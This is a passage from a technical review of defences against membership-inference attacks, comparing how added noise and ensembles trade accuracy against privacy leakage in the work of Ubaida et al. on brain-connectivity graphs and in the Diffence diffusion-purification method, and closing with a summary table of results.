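Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, show that the effect of noise depends greatly on which quantity it is added to. They used brain scans of 871 people from 17 sites to distinguish people with autism from typically developing people. Their work began as an audit of a system with a reported accuracy of 0.999. One fault in that system was that its privacy analysis used probabilities generated from the correct diagnoses, not from a model.

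The ensemble is a weighted average of two predictors. One is a support vector machine, a classical classifier, which uses correlations between activity in different brain regions. The other uses details such as age, sex and IQ. Combining them raised the diagnostic AUC from 0.679 to 0.682, a difference that could easily be chance ($p=0.72$). The ensemble therefore improved accuracy too little to offset the effect of noise.

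In the first privacy test, Ubaida and colleagues added noise while fitting the two combining weights, at a stated $\varepsilon$ of about 6.4. The diagnostic AUC was 0.703 with and without the noise. However, the noise protects only the two weights. The sites still send each person's exact probabilities to be combined, and a membership attack can use those.

They then added noise to the probabilities as well. With a noise scale of 2 on numbers between 0 and 1, the diagnostic AUC fell from 0.690 to 0.519, close to guessing. The AUC fell most of the way with much less noise, and a simple formula describes the decline:

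$$\text{AUC}(\sigma)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.690)\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

This assumes that the original probabilities are roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation $s$ within each diagnostic group. Choosing $s=0.2$ reproduces the measurements well:

| Noise scale $\sigma$ | Measured diagnostic AUC | AUC from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| 0.5 | 0.578 | 0.573 |
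| 1 | 0.540 | 0.539 |
| 2 | 0.519 | 0.520 |

The noise obscured the differences between people that the diagnosis relies on, and an attacker relies on differences in the same outputs. Ubaida and colleagues trained a graph network, which treats brain regions as connected points, on half of the participants and then attacked it. Noise of scale 2 cut the AUC of a confidence-threshold attack from 0.715 to 0.539, and that of an attack with ten shadow models from 0.710 to 0.526.

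The threshold attack kept 18% of its advantage, measured as the distance from 0.5, and the diagnosis kept 10%. This comparison is rough because the diagnostic figures come from the combined predictor and the attack figures from the single graph network. That network was also an easy target because it classified its training participants 30.5 points more accurately than the rest. Its diagnostic AUC was only 0.610 before any noise was added.

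A larger ensemble would not fix this design, because reducing noise of scale 2 to 0.2 by averaging takes 100 predictors with independent noise, and if they all train on the same people, the privacy loss rises tenfold. In a separate test, a server averaged the parameters of networks from the 17 sites over 30 rounds. The average diagnostic AUC was 0.630 without noise and 0.500 with noisy updates, even though averaging had reduced the noise about fourfold. The stated $\varepsilon$ was 58, which is too large to give a useful privacy guarantee.

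Ubaida and colleagues describe their privacy budgets as illustrative. The formula applies when the owner clips each person's gradient, but their code clipped the average over a batch. The $\varepsilon$ of about 6.4 covers the fitting of the combining weights but not the release of noisy probabilities. For these tests, they also used data from every site, including the one held out for testing, to correct the scans for differences between scanners, so the accuracies are probably too high.

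### Noise that a diffusion model removes again

Diffence adds noise to the query image and then removes most of it before classification. A diffusion model does the cleaning. This is a network that learns to turn noisy images back into clear ones, and people normally use it to generate pictures. In the method of Peng, Naseh and Houmansadr, in *DIFFENCE* (2025), the owner takes four steps:

1. The owner classifies the original image and records the predicted class.
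2. The owner adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to the image $x_0$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

and uses the diffusion model to reconstruct a clear image. A smaller $\bar\alpha_t$ means more noise. The owner normally repeats this 30 times.

3. The owner classifies the reconstructions and discards any whose predicted class differs from the original's.
4. The owner returns the probabilities for one of the remaining reconstructions.

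With the usual noise schedule and pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, their default setting keeps about 87% of each pixel's value and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.49. The reconstruction still shows the same object, but its fine details differ, so the network has never trained on that exact image, even if the original was in the training set.

In the strongest version, the owner has some known member and non-member records, looks for the confidence range where the two groups overlap most, and prefers reconstructions whose confidence falls in that range. An owner without such records picks a reconstruction at random.

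Diffence uses one classifier, so it combines noise with an ensemble only when the owner adds it to a network trained with SELENA. Peng and colleagues report all four measurements needed to separate the effects. The table averages their results for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, using the version with known records. Each attack figure is the highest from five attacks.

| Defence | Attack accuracy | Attack AUC | Test accuracy against the undefended network |
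|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 0.791 | – |
| Diffence | 65.4% | 0.681 | no change |
| SELENA | 60.9% | 0.622 | −2.1 points |
| SELENA and Diffence | 55.2% | 0.560 | −2.1 points |

Peng and colleagues report that adding Diffence to SELENA cut attack accuracy by 9.3% and AUC by 10.0%, relative to SELENA alone. Attack accuracy fell by 5.7 percentage points, which was about half of the attacker's remaining advantage over guessing. On the undefended network, Diffence removed 44% of the attacker's advantage. The two defences therefore seem to address partly different sources of leakage, unlike EPD and its added noise.

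Choosing a reconstruction at random gave slightly weaker protection for the SELENA network, with an attack accuracy of 57.2%. On SVHN, the only dataset tested with LiRA, this random choice cut the highest TPR at 0.1% FPR by 64% for the undefended network and by an average of 53% for six defended ones.

On the averages in the table, SELENA with Diffence leaked about as much as DP-SGD alone. Attacks on DP-SGD were 56.2% accurate, and it lowered test accuracy by 9.1 points. These averages don't show that the combination protects exposed records as well as DP-SGD does. Aerni and colleagues found that SELENA leaked far more than low-noise DP-SGD when they attacked canaries, and Peng and colleagues didn't use canaries in their tests.

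Diffence would probably help little in that test, because it never changes the predicted class. Peng and colleagues confirmed that two label-only attacks worked almost equally well with and without it. The stronger attack had an AUC of 0.597 against SELENA in both cases. The main comparison leaves out label-only attacks, so an attacker who can choose any method may do better than the 0.560 in the table.

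The diffusion model is a second possible source of leakage because, by default, it trains on the same private images as the classifier. The researchers assume that the attacker never sees its reconstructions. A public model trained on a different image collection avoids this problem but gave weaker protection, reducing attack AUC by an average of only 4.8% across the same three datasets.

#### When averaging the reconstructions improves accuracy

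The owner can average the classifier's predictions for all the reconstructions instead of choosing one. This ensemble combines one network's answers to several noisy versions of a query. Peng and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 with a public diffusion model trained on 50,000 images, twice as many as the classifier.

The undefended network's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 83.2%, while attack AUC fell from 0.759 to 0.693. The SELENA network's accuracy rose from 79.2% to 79.8%, still below the undefended network's original 81.4%, and attack AUC fell from 0.601 to 0.570. The accuracy of a network trained with DP-SGD also rose by a percentage point, to 75.7%.

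This is a real gain over a single undefended network, but the extra images used to train the diffusion model probably explain part of it. The baseline is also fairly weak, with accuracy well below the 89.2% that Rahmani and colleagues reached with a different network by heavily altering the training images. A fair test of Diffence's accuracy would start from a classifier trained that way, or one trained on the same additional images.

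The averaged version also gives some evidence about repeated queries, because an attacker could average the answers much as the owner did here. If Diffence only added random error to the outputs, averaging would restore most of the original leakage. But attack AUC stayed below the undefended network's, which suggests that reconstruction removes some membership information that averaging repeated queries can't recover.

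The table lists each test with the baseline for its accuracy figure. "AUC" in the accuracy column means diagnostic AUC.

| Test | Noise | Ensemble | Attack result | Change in accuracy | Baseline for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordon and colleagues | Laplace, on votes | Boosted trees on repeated splits | No attack | +1.3 to +1.9 points | One split at the same $\varepsilon$ |
| Fu and colleagues, EPD | None | Target, base model and judge | Loss threshold: AUC 0.76 → 0.60; reversed LiRA: 0.55 → 0.77 | −2.4 points | Undefended target model |
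| Fu and colleagues, EPD with noise | Gaussian, on logits | Same | AUC changes between −0.01 and +0.05 | Not reported | – |
| Ubaida and colleagues, weights | Gaussian, while fitting two weights | Imaging and demographic predictors | No attack | AUC 0.703 → 0.703 | Same ensemble without noise |
| Ubaida and colleagues, probabilities | Gaussian, on probabilities and while fitting the weights | Same, but the attack targets one graph network | Confidence threshold: AUC 0.715 → 0.539 | AUC 0.690 → 0.519 | Same ensemble without noise |
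| Ubaida and colleagues, averaged networks | Gaussian, on updates | Average of networks from 17 sites | No attack | AUC 0.630 → 0.500 | Same average without noise |
| Peng and colleagues, with SELENA | Gaussian, on the query, then reconstruction | SELENA | Best of five: accuracy 60.9% → 55.2% | None | SELENA, itself 2.1 points below the undefended network |
| Peng and colleagues, averaged reconstructions | Same | One network's answers to several reconstructions | AUC 0.759 → 0.693 | +1.8 points | One undefended network |
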